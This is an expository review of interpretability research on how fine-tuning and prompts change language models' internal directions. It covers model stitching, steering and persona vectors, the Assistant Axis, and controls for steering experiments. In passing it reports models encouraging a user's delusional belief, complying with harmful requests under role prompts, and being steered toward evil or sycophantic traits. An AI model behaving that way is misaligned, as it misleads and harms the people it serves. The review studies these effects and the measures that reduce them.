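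What the base models represented about the negated statements is less clear. In this set, a negated statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the result, even if the model has never combined that fact with the word "not". Another test by Laubrock supports this possibility. A probe trained on statements without "not" sorted the negated ones the wrong way round in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models (−1.28 and −1.43), but the right way round after SFT (+0.69 and +3.05). The base models represented the fact needed for the answer, but SFT may have added the step that applies the negation. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would be a better test.

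### Joining two checkpoints

To find the layers responsible for these changes, Laubrock used model stitching, which builds one network from two checkpoints. The first few layers come from one checkpoint and the rest from the other. The residual stream passes from the first group to the second unchanged, which works because both checkpoints started from the same weights. If the hybrid answers like the checkpoint that supplied its first few layers, the weights that make the difference are in those layers.

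The table shows d′ for Apertus, which has 32 layers. The negation values come from a subset of 300 pairs, for which the maximum is 4.15.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Authorship of summaries | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All base | – | +0.43 | −0.87 |
| 8 base | 24 SFT | +0.59 | 4.15 |
| 8 SFT | 24 base | −0.50 | 1.21 |
| All SFT | – | −0.04 | 4.15 |

The first eight layers determine the result for authorship. The hybrid with eight SFT layers at the bottom does badly, even though its other 24 layers come from the base model. For negation, eight base layers at the bottom leave the repair intact, twelve remove most of it (1.33), and sixteen remove all of it (−0.94). Results for OLMo 2 were similar, with the authorship change spread over layers 1 to 14 and the negation repair mostly in layers 9 to 16.

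Stitching itself may have affected the authorship result, because the hybrid that scored −0.50 did worse than either of its parents. The hybrids behaved almost exactly like their parents on the affirmative facts, so stitching doesn't disrupt the models in general. But those judgments were far from chance, and judgments near chance are easier to disrupt. On the chats, eight base layers again removed the effect of SFT, but eight SFT layers did not produce it.

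Stitching replaces the state at every token position. To find out which positions matter, Laubrock used activation patching between checkpoints. This involves running both checkpoints on the same prompt, copying the first checkpoint's states after a given layer into the second at chosen positions only, and measuring how far the second checkpoint's d′ moves towards the first's.

At layer 16, halfway up the network, exchanging the base and SFT models' states for the textbook summary had almost no effect. The Apertus SFT model went from −0.04 to −0.11 when it received the base model's states for the summary. It rose to +0.41, close to the base model's +0.43, when it instead received the base model's states for the question and answer cue that follow the summary. Giving the base model the SFT model's states for those later positions lowered it from +0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.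 In the lower layers, the summary's states carried part of the difference between the base and SFT models in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2.

In all four models that Laubrock traced, the repair for negation was also at the positions after the statement from about the middle of the network upwards. The models differed in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, the SFT model's states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair to the base model at layer 12. The base model's upper layers could already use these new states, so SFT had changed the representation and the old readout was good enough. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while the positions after it carried 96% by layer 10.

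These exchanges show where the difference between two checkpoints is at a given layer, but not which computation produced it, because the positions after a text already contain information that lower layers moved there from the text.

Laubrock also tested how well probes for authorship transferred between checkpoints. At the text positions, the probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

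### Teaching a readout with 2,000 examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped with one judgment and harmed the other. Among the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

Laubrock tested whether such examples matter by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations and, in most versions, about 2,000 short judgments of German news articles. One version used correct authorship labels, another used random ones, and a third used judgments of whether the article was about a given topic. The table shows d′ for the answers after fine-tuning.

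| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on both kinds of news and on the summaries, but pushed them below chance on the chats. Probes on the chats still reached 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model, so the model still represented the relevant information. Its answers on the chats seem to have relied on the features that distinguish AI from human news, which are misleading for chats.

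Laubrock checked this explanation by training a probe on news in the base model and using it to score the 300 chats. The scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the same news articles gave lower correlations, 0.32 and 0.43. Training on correct labels had apparently made the answers follow something the base model already represented.

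A small amount of training can therefore make a readout better or worse. It is still unclear whether this explains the decline in the official OLMo 2 model, because the version with no added judgments did not reproduce that decline.

### A direction that works only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also give an existing direction a new effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. This model often backtracks, dropping one line of reasoning and trying another, typically after the word "Wait".

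GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked in 300 of its reasoning texts. Ward and colleagues ran both the reasoning model and the base model on these texts and recorded the activations at layer 10. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average just before backtracking. Activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, worked best.

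The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model.

The researchers compared adding the base backtracking vector with five other changes to the reasoning model's activations: adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activation, and adding vectors for two other parts of reasoning, making deductions and setting up the problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than the others, although noise also made "Wait" more common. When they multiplied the vector by the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, it did not directly favour "wait" or "but", so its effect depends on what the later layers compute from it.

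Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. They found the direction active in much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and found backtracking where the direction was inactive. They therefore regard the direction as one part of a larger mechanism. They measured the effect of steering by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that changed course using different words would have scored zero.

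Even so, the result means that a prompt that raised activation along this direction as much as steering did would not by itself make base Llama backtrack, because the model's later layers don't turn that activation into backtracking. A prompt can reactivate a behaviour through a direction only if the later layers still respond to that direction by producing the behaviour.

### The part of a state that a model can report

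A property can affect what a model does without being available for it to report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's state that it can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a tiny change to the state h at one layer changes the final-layer state at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

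J = mean(∂h_final / ∂h)

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final states into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "soccer" now or later.

The researchers also computed ordinary concept vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", and split each vector in two. The first part was the closest match they could build from 16 token directions, and the second was the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the chosen item for another along the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped along the remainder at the same strength.

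The lens selects directions by their effect on output, so some advantage for the small part is expected. The remainder's weak influence matters more here, because the remainder makes up most of an ordinary concept vector. A prompt could therefore raise the projection onto such a vector mostly through the part that has little effect on what the model reports.

A question can also bring information the model already uses into the reportable part. When Claude continues a passage with regular line breaks, it has to keep track of line length. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens during this task, and swapping the token directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. When they asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed the answer to 65.

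Post-training changes when information reaches this form. In one example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. The post-trained model's lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the user's message. At the same point, the base model's lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels".

Even a representation that the model can report does not always determine its reply. The researchers made the post-trained model begin its answer with an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. The lens also misses concepts that don't fit in a single token.

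### When behaviour returns by another route

The return of a behaviour does not show that the old mechanism has returned too. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two return together by building steering into the weights of five post-trained models. In one set of experiments, they changed the layers to write more strongly along a direction for brief answers, and the average answer to a request for a short summary fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens.

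After the edited models were fine-tuned on ordinary data, the average was 68.6 tokens, so most of the effect remained. In SOLAR-10.7B, however, the average rose from 72.1 back to 128.2, slightly above its original 126.5. Yet across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights. The runs where the behaviour returned most were not reliably those where the edited direction regained the most strength.

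For the brevity result, Glass and colleagues report answer lengths for unedited models after reinforcement learning but not after SFT, so SFT might have lengthened SOLAR's answers even without an edit. They did include that comparison for a second edit, which affected refusal, and SFT again partly restored the original behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. They did not trace how the behaviour returned or test whether the edited direction still controlled it.

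Evidence from fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about prompting, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting doesn't. A prompt could still restore a behaviour through a different mechanism.

### What a prompt can do about the readout

A prompt can improve a readout without changing the weights, because the model's states after a text depend on everything that came before. When Laubrock placed 16 labelled texts before each test text, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the summaries. The post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five direct comparisons. The examples show which cues go with which label, so the improvement combines what the model already represented with what the prompt supplied. Sensitivity could also improve without any rise along the authorship direction, in which case the prompt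 would have revealed an ability without reactivating that direction.

Other prompts change the answers without making them more accurate. Laubrock added one sentence telling the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. The base models raised them by 6–51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models raised them by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general. Sensitivity, which measures how well the answers distinguish human from AI texts, changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

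## How prompts move a model along its internal directions

A prompt changes what a model computes at every later token position. Much of this change is a shift in the residual stream that is similar whatever text the model processes next, and in that respect prompting resembles steering. But the shift doesn't always follow the direction that researchers have linked to the prompted behaviour. Prompts that assign a character can move a model a long way along one such direction, the Assistant Axis. But in studies of empathy and of models that play users, prompts changed the replies considerably with little movement along the expected direction.

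### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues base their account, in which examples and steering both shift the odds of a persona, on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the model's next answer will fit either a certain persona or the model's usual behaviour. The odds of the persona are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. On a logarithmic scale, the odds after a prompt equal the prior odds plus the weight of the evidence in the prompt. Each example in which an assistant answers as the persona would is a piece of evidence. Steering changes the prior odds instead, so it adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Together they give

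log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. N is the number of examples and γ is the weight of the first one. Because α is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each further example count for less, which matches earlier studies of long prompts. The steering term rests on the assumption that later layers read the log-odds linearly from the residual stream.

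The table shows an invented example with b = −12, γ = 3 and α = 0.5, where steering adds 6 to the log-odds. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −6 | 0.2% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% | 3 | 95% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 6 | 99.8% |
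| 25 | 3 | 95% | 9 | 99.99% |

The log-odds rise steadily, but the answers switch. Without steering, the first four examples make no visible difference, and then the probability climbs from 5% to 95% between 9 and 25 examples. The switch comes where the log-odds cross zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 16 examples without steering and 4 with it. The same push takes the probability from 5% to 95% when the prompt has nine examples and does almost nothing when it has none. A small final addition to a prompt can therefore seem to unlock a behaviour when the earlier text had already done most of the work.

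To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 statements. Three sets expressed psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic attitudes, and two expressed nihilistic ones. After seeing up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, the model had to say whether each statement was something it would say. The correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B comes from steering strengths that the researchers left out when they fitted the four constants. The predicted switch points also matched the observed ones closely (0.97). The equation did about as well on a Qwen model, a Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed only a few examples to switch. It did less well (0.87) on personas that the model already tended to accept, such as one with an interest in science. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards 50%.

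These experiments measure a change of stance rather than a new ability. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the rest, so a general lean towards "yes" can't explain the results. The model had to recognise which statements suited the persona. But an assistant that rejects the psychopathic statements and accepts the others already separates the two groups, and the examples only reversed which group it endorsed.

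The equation also fitted a task in which the prompt's examples taught the model a new rule, which was to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences from financial news (0.96). A good fit therefore doesn't show whether a prompt revives an old disposition or teaches the model something new.

The fit is also only to outputs, while the account assumes that examples move the model's internal state towards the same concept vector that steering uses. A side experiment complicates this. When Bigelow and colleagues computed the steering vector with examples already in the prompt, its cosine with the original vector dropped suddenly after the first example was in place. (Some researchers also argue that no prompt can reproduce a steered state exactly.)

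### A push that varies from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the push from a prompt directly. They had a model write a reply under a prompt that asked for, say, sycophancy. They then ran the same reply through the model without that prompt and subtracted the states at each token:

Δ = h(with the prompt) − h(without it)

If prompts worked like ordinary steering, Δ would be the same at every token, but it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a replacement for the prompt that adds a single direction z, with a strength that depends on the model's current state:

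h ← h + λ · max(0, h · w + u) · z

The vector w and the number u determine which tokens receive a push. The table compares several versions on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The scores measure how strongly the replies expressed each trait, at steering strengths that kept them as coherent as the replies to a prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
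|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, constant strength, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned direction, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned direction, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned directions, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned directions, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

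One direction per layer was enough to match the prompt, and the internal states matched too. For sycophancy in the smallest model, the version in the fifth row was closer to the prompt's states from layer 10 onwards than a paraphrase of the prompt was. Constant pushes in every layer worked nearly as well as varying ones, apparently because later layers redistribute the effect to the right tokens.

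A single direction per layer was sometimes too simple to replace an instruction about format. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the gap between the model's states with the replacement and its states with the prompt.

The persona results make it plausible that a character prompt acts through a small number of directions. But Heyman and Vandeputte trained the direction z to imitate the prompt, so it may differ from the direction you would find by comparing two sets of texts. They also studied only post-trained models, so their results don't show whether z existed before post-training.

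### Shifts and changes of shape

A uniform push also has limits that depend on the task. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images after two different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for a single mathematical map that would turn the states under one instruction into the states under the other, and tested it on items left out of the fitting. They tried five kinds of map, from simple to flexible:

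- a shift, which adds the same vector to every state;
- a shift with a rotation and one overall change of size;
- a version that can also stretch each rotated axis by a different amount;
- an affine map, which can mix all the dimensions in any linear way;
- a small neural network.

Across three language models and three models that also process images, the shift accounted for the largest share of the change. But a shift doesn't change the distances between items, which determine how the items group. In a toy stream with one dimension for topic and one for emotion, suppose four stories lie at (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) under the topic instruction. Stories on different topics are at least 4 apart, and stories on the same topic are 1 apart. Adding (3, 1) to all four points leaves these distances the same. To group the stories by emotion instead, the model has to shrink the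 first dimension and stretch the second.

The real models did regroup the items to suit the instruction, and more so in later layers. The affine map was the simplest that nearly reproduced the new grouping. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. A shift alone moved the output substantially towards the other instruction's task, and each more flexible map improved the result further. They tested only plain instructions, so prompts with examples may have different effects.

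A uniform rise along a direction explains a new tone, character or stance more naturally than it explains a hidden ability such as better judgment. If later layers classify each item by its position along a line, adding the same amount to every position moves the criterion but leaves d′ unchanged. Better judgment usually requires the states for different items to spread out differently. A shift can still cause this indirectly if it changes which neurons fire, as the offset in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 study did.

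### The Assistant Axis

A uniform shift suits a change of character, so prompts that assign roles are a good place to look for movement along a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each role and had each model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply was in character. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the replies that passed to get a vector for each role.

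Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 of these directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The leading direction was similar in all three models, with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator and consultant at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultant end of this direction but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine directions.

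Lu and colleagues defined the axis itself more simply:

v = mean(h as the default assistant) − mean(role vectors)

where the second average includes only replies that fully adopted the role. At the middle layer, this vector had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the leading component in each model.

Steering along the axis changes how fully a model adopts a role given in a prompt. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style that the prompts had not requested.

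At least part of this structure predates post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma base model on replies that its post-trained version had written in character, and found nearly identical principal components in the two models. This shows that the base model encodes the differences between characters. To test whether it also uses them, they took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the base models with it as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end made the continuations describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious mission less often. After "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly" and "helpful" became more common.

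The axis already had an effect in the base models, where it favoured helpful human professionals. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training built the assistant on these characters and added further associations, such as being an AI. A prompt that moves a model along the axis therefore uses distinctions the model learned in pretraining, although the assistant end has since acquired a new meaning.

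A single axis may not cover every prompt, either. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports an alignment of 0.62 between the Chinese and English axes, the lowest for any language with plentiful training text, so a projection onto the English axis could miss part of a Chinese prompt's effect.

### Drift and the loose tie

Models can also move along the axis without any role prompt. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The replies stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

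The user's latest message affected where the model's next reply fell on the axis more than the model's previous position did. A numerical summary of that message's meaning explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures moved it away, as did demands that it describe its experience or reflect on its own workings. In one conversation that began with a role prompt, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range. Much of the drift may therefore happen because conversations lead users to write different messages.

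To find out whether position on the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented it from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ = 2, capping adds 1.5 along v to a state that projects to 0.5, raising its projection to 2. It leaves a state that projects to 3 unchanged. The researchers set τ near the average projection for default replies and applied capping in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

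Some test prompts assigned the model characters who would comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful replies to these prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly based on results from the same prompts, so the figure may be somewhat high. They also replayed whole conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief. With capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

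This is close to the third condition for reactivation, that cancelling the change along a direction removes the behaviour. Here the change is a fall instead of a rise, and restoring the default level removed much, but not all, of the behaviour. Capping random directions by similar amounts would show how much of the effect is specific to this axis.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the assistant starts with favourable prior odds, which a conversation can outweigh. An emotional or philosophical exchange may be enough to do this because such exchanges rarely involve anyone who talks like a consultant in the text a model learned from.

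Newer work suggests that models can drift from their usual manner in coding as well. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations on long sessions of agentic coding, in which a model works through a task in many steps (9,643 in the main session). Some models began to drift almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Shortening the history to save space did not reliably reset them, but a single anchoring message largely did. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. These changes in behaviour don't show whether the models moved along anything like the Assistant Axis.

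Some developers now try to strengthen a model's tie to its assistant identity during training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the model for keeping its identity as an AI assistant, both when answering ordinary questions and when facing attempts to change that identity.

### When replies change but the direction barely moves

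A role prompt can also change behaviour while leaving the readout of a direction intact. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a vector trained on the default assistant's preferences between tasks. The researchers added it while the model played six different personas, pushing one task up and the other down. Reversing the push moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average. The personas thus seem to choose through the same direction as the assistant, with the prompt affecting which tasks score high on it. An alternative explanation is that the vector tracks compliance with the persona prompt. (Probes for truth under persona prompts raise a similar question.)

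In other cases, most of a prompt's effect lies outside the directions researchers have found. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, studied replies to people seeking support. Automatic classifiers scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy: emotional reaction, interpretation of the person's situation, and questions that invite the person to say more. For each aspect, the researchers computed a direction from 100 replies that showed it and 100 that didn't. Steering along each direction raised the matching score in all three models they tested.

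They then compared prompts such as "You are a cynical person" with a neutral version. The cynical prompt lowered the score for emotional reaction by as much as 0.74. Yet across all personas and models, the average cosine between the model's state and the emotional-reaction direction changed by at most 0.055. The three directions together contained only 2.6–3.1% of the squared length of the shift that persona prompts caused.

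A small share of the shift can still have a large effect. Three random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would contain only about 0.07% of a shift, so the overlap is far above chance. Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude also showed that a small part of a vector can have most of the influence on what a model reports. Stronger evidence comes from steering, which moved the score and the projection together in the Llama and Mistral models, whereas persona prompts often changed the score with much less movement along the direction. Something else in the shift probably contributes, and cancelling the movement along the empathy directions under the cynical prompt would show how much it contributes.

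Developers often have a language model play the user when they test AI agents, but the simulated users tend to be too polite, patient and cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a direction for the user role. Because both averages came from the same conversations, most differences in subject matter cancelled out.

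To test steering along this direction, the researchers asked the model to write requests for help with various tasks and rated them from 1 to 5 for resemblance to real users' messages. At layer 11, steering raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. At layers 11 to 13, steering also did better than a prompt that asked for a user-like message.

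Prompts had a much weaker effect on the model's position along the direction itself. In another set of conversations, the average projection was −1.69 when the prompt gave only the user's goal. Adding details of the user's writing style lowered it slightly, to −1.80, and a full profile gave −1.78. Adding demographic details raised it to −1.65. These differences are small, but more detailed instructions for playing a user clearly did not move the model far towards the user role. Under all four prompts, the projection fell as the conversation went on.

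Detailed prompts can nevertheless make the replies more realistic. When the model played a student in a mathematics lesson, Jeong and colleagues rated its similarity to real students from 1 to 5. The basic prompt scored 2.61, and steering raised this to 2.73. A prompt with a student profile, a target length and step-by-step reasoning scored 3.50. Across different prompts, similarity correlated only moderately with activity along the user-role direction (0.43, or 0.31 after allowing for reply length).

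Strong steering also exaggerated the role. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages and the unsteered model in 39%, but the strongly steered model did so in 57%. Adding strong steering to a prompt that described a student's writing style lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20 and made the details of the profile harder to recognise. The direction seems to capture what users have in common, so a strong push along it can obscure the traits of the individual user that a prompt describes.

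## What a steering result shows, and whether a prompt could match it

In a typical steering experiment, researchers add a vector with a name such as "evil" or "backtracking" to the residual stream, and the model starts to behave that way. This shows that the later layers can turn the altered state into the behaviour. Researchers need further evidence to conclude that the vector represents the property in its name, that the model uses the same direction when nobody is steering it, or that some prompt could have the same effect. There is also a mathematical objection to the last claim.

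### Controls

The simplest control is a run with the steering strength set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes one and has the model always pick its most probable token, so any difference between two outputs comes from the vector. The run also shows whether the copy of the model used for steering differs from the one that produced the original replies.

Another standard control is a random vector of the same length. Length matters because a longer vector disturbs the model more, so *Steering Awareness* (2025) rescales vectors to a common length before comparing methods for making them. If a random vector also produces the behaviour, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance itself.

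Random vectors are easy to beat, though. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, and a random vector points mainly along the latter. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a harder control. They take the texts that would normally define the concept, sort them into two groups at random and subtract the averages. The resulting vector reflects how the model's activations really vary, but the labels no longer carry the concept. (It also tends to be short, because the two averages nearly coincide, so a fair comparison requires rescaling it.)

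Steering with a vector for an unrelated concept, made the same way, tests whether the effect is specific. Ward and colleagues' comparison of backtracking with other parts of reasoning was a test of this kind. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla looked for specificity in the vectors themselves, using a sparse autoencoder to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large dictionary of learned features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. These results are a reason not to assume that a vector represents the concept it is named after, but the dictionary is only an approximation, and it may spread one concept over several features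 or label features badly.

A vector might also work just by promoting certain words. For example, one that raises the score of "arrr" at every token could be mistaken for a pirate vector. Ward and colleagues checked for this by computing which tokens their vector favoured directly. Another check is to add the vector only briefly. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, add it at the last token of the prompt, or over five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue without it. On mathematics problems, this could still affect how the model formatted its final answer after writing out its reasoning, long after any direct boost to certain words would have ended. But the vector may have changed an early word that influenced everything after it, and their experiments do not separate this from a lasting change in the model's internal state.

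Finally, researchers need to check that the steered text still makes sense. Yang and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed a concept, how relevant they were to the request and how fluent they were. The table shows results for 50 concepts in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, as changes from the unsteered model. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

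| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's trained replacement, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

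The usual way to find a direction is to take the difference of averages, but steering with it strengthens the concept only a little and does almost as much damage. The effect on the concept carries over to other languages, but the damage roughly doubles. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two model sizes. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having greater side effects overall. So even when steering and prompting produce the same trait, they change the model's behaviour in different ways.

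### Persona vectors and circular extraction

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe the method, each trait has five instructions to show it, five to show the opposite, and 20 questions. Each instruction goes in front of each question, and the model writes ten replies to every combination. Another model removes replies that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The persona vector is the average activation over the replies that show the trait minus the average over those that don't. Lu and colleagues applied a version of this method to 240 traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied one to 53.

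Using such a vector to explain what a persona prompt does is circular. The vector is computed as the average difference that persona prompts make to the model's activations, so another persona prompt will almost certainly increase the activations' projection onto it. That increase would meet the second condition for reactivation but would be little evidence of what caused the behaviour.

The vector may also contain more than the trait. A model instructed to be evil has to perform, whereas a model instructed to be kind can mostly behave as usual. Subtracting the kind average from the evil one therefore removes whatever is common to following any instruction, but not the performance. Suppose a toy residual stream has one dimension for malice and another for acting. If the evil replies average (3, 4) and the kind ones (0, 1), the persona vector is (3, 3). A pantomime pirate's reply at (0, 4)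 has no malice, but it projects to 2.8 on this vector, compared with 0.7 for the average kind reply.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the recipe to base models, which don't follow instructions reliably. The prompt describes a man called Alex, who is either malicious or principled, then presents a situation that begins "If Alex". A vector from a base model can show that a direction existed before post-training, but this vector still comes from a character described in the prompt.

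The LessWrong post *We're Talking Past Our Models* shows how poorly a persona vector's name can describe it. The post rebuilt the evil vector in Qwen2.5-7B with the original code. Replies steered with it scored 92.89 out of 100 for evil. The post then added a new word to the vocabulary, trained only that word's embedding on the steered replies, and asked the model what the word meant. The model's answers were mainly about existential dread. For sycophancy, the new word meant something closer to warmth.

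The new word might have picked up a quirk of the steered text, since a word trained on the original prompted replies did mean evil. In a second test, which did not depend on the new word, the researchers prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil. Its replies projected about as high on the evil vector as the steered replies did, but scored only 18.71 for evil. Replies prompted to be "warm but not sycophantic" also projected highly on the sycophancy vector, but scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for steered replies. A high projection on the evil vector is therefore poor evidence of evil. One commenter suggested that the training replies sound more like a drama student playing a villain than like real wickedness.

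Extracting the steering vector from unprompted behaviour would keep the instruction out of it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* comes close to this. It takes the average activation at the start of the reply on items labelled "derail" because of the model's own replies, and subtracts the average on the other items. The paper computes the vector from half of its 100 items and tests it on the other half. The two groups don't differ in their instructions, but they may differ in subject matter. If most of the derailing items are about one subject, the vector will also represent that subject.

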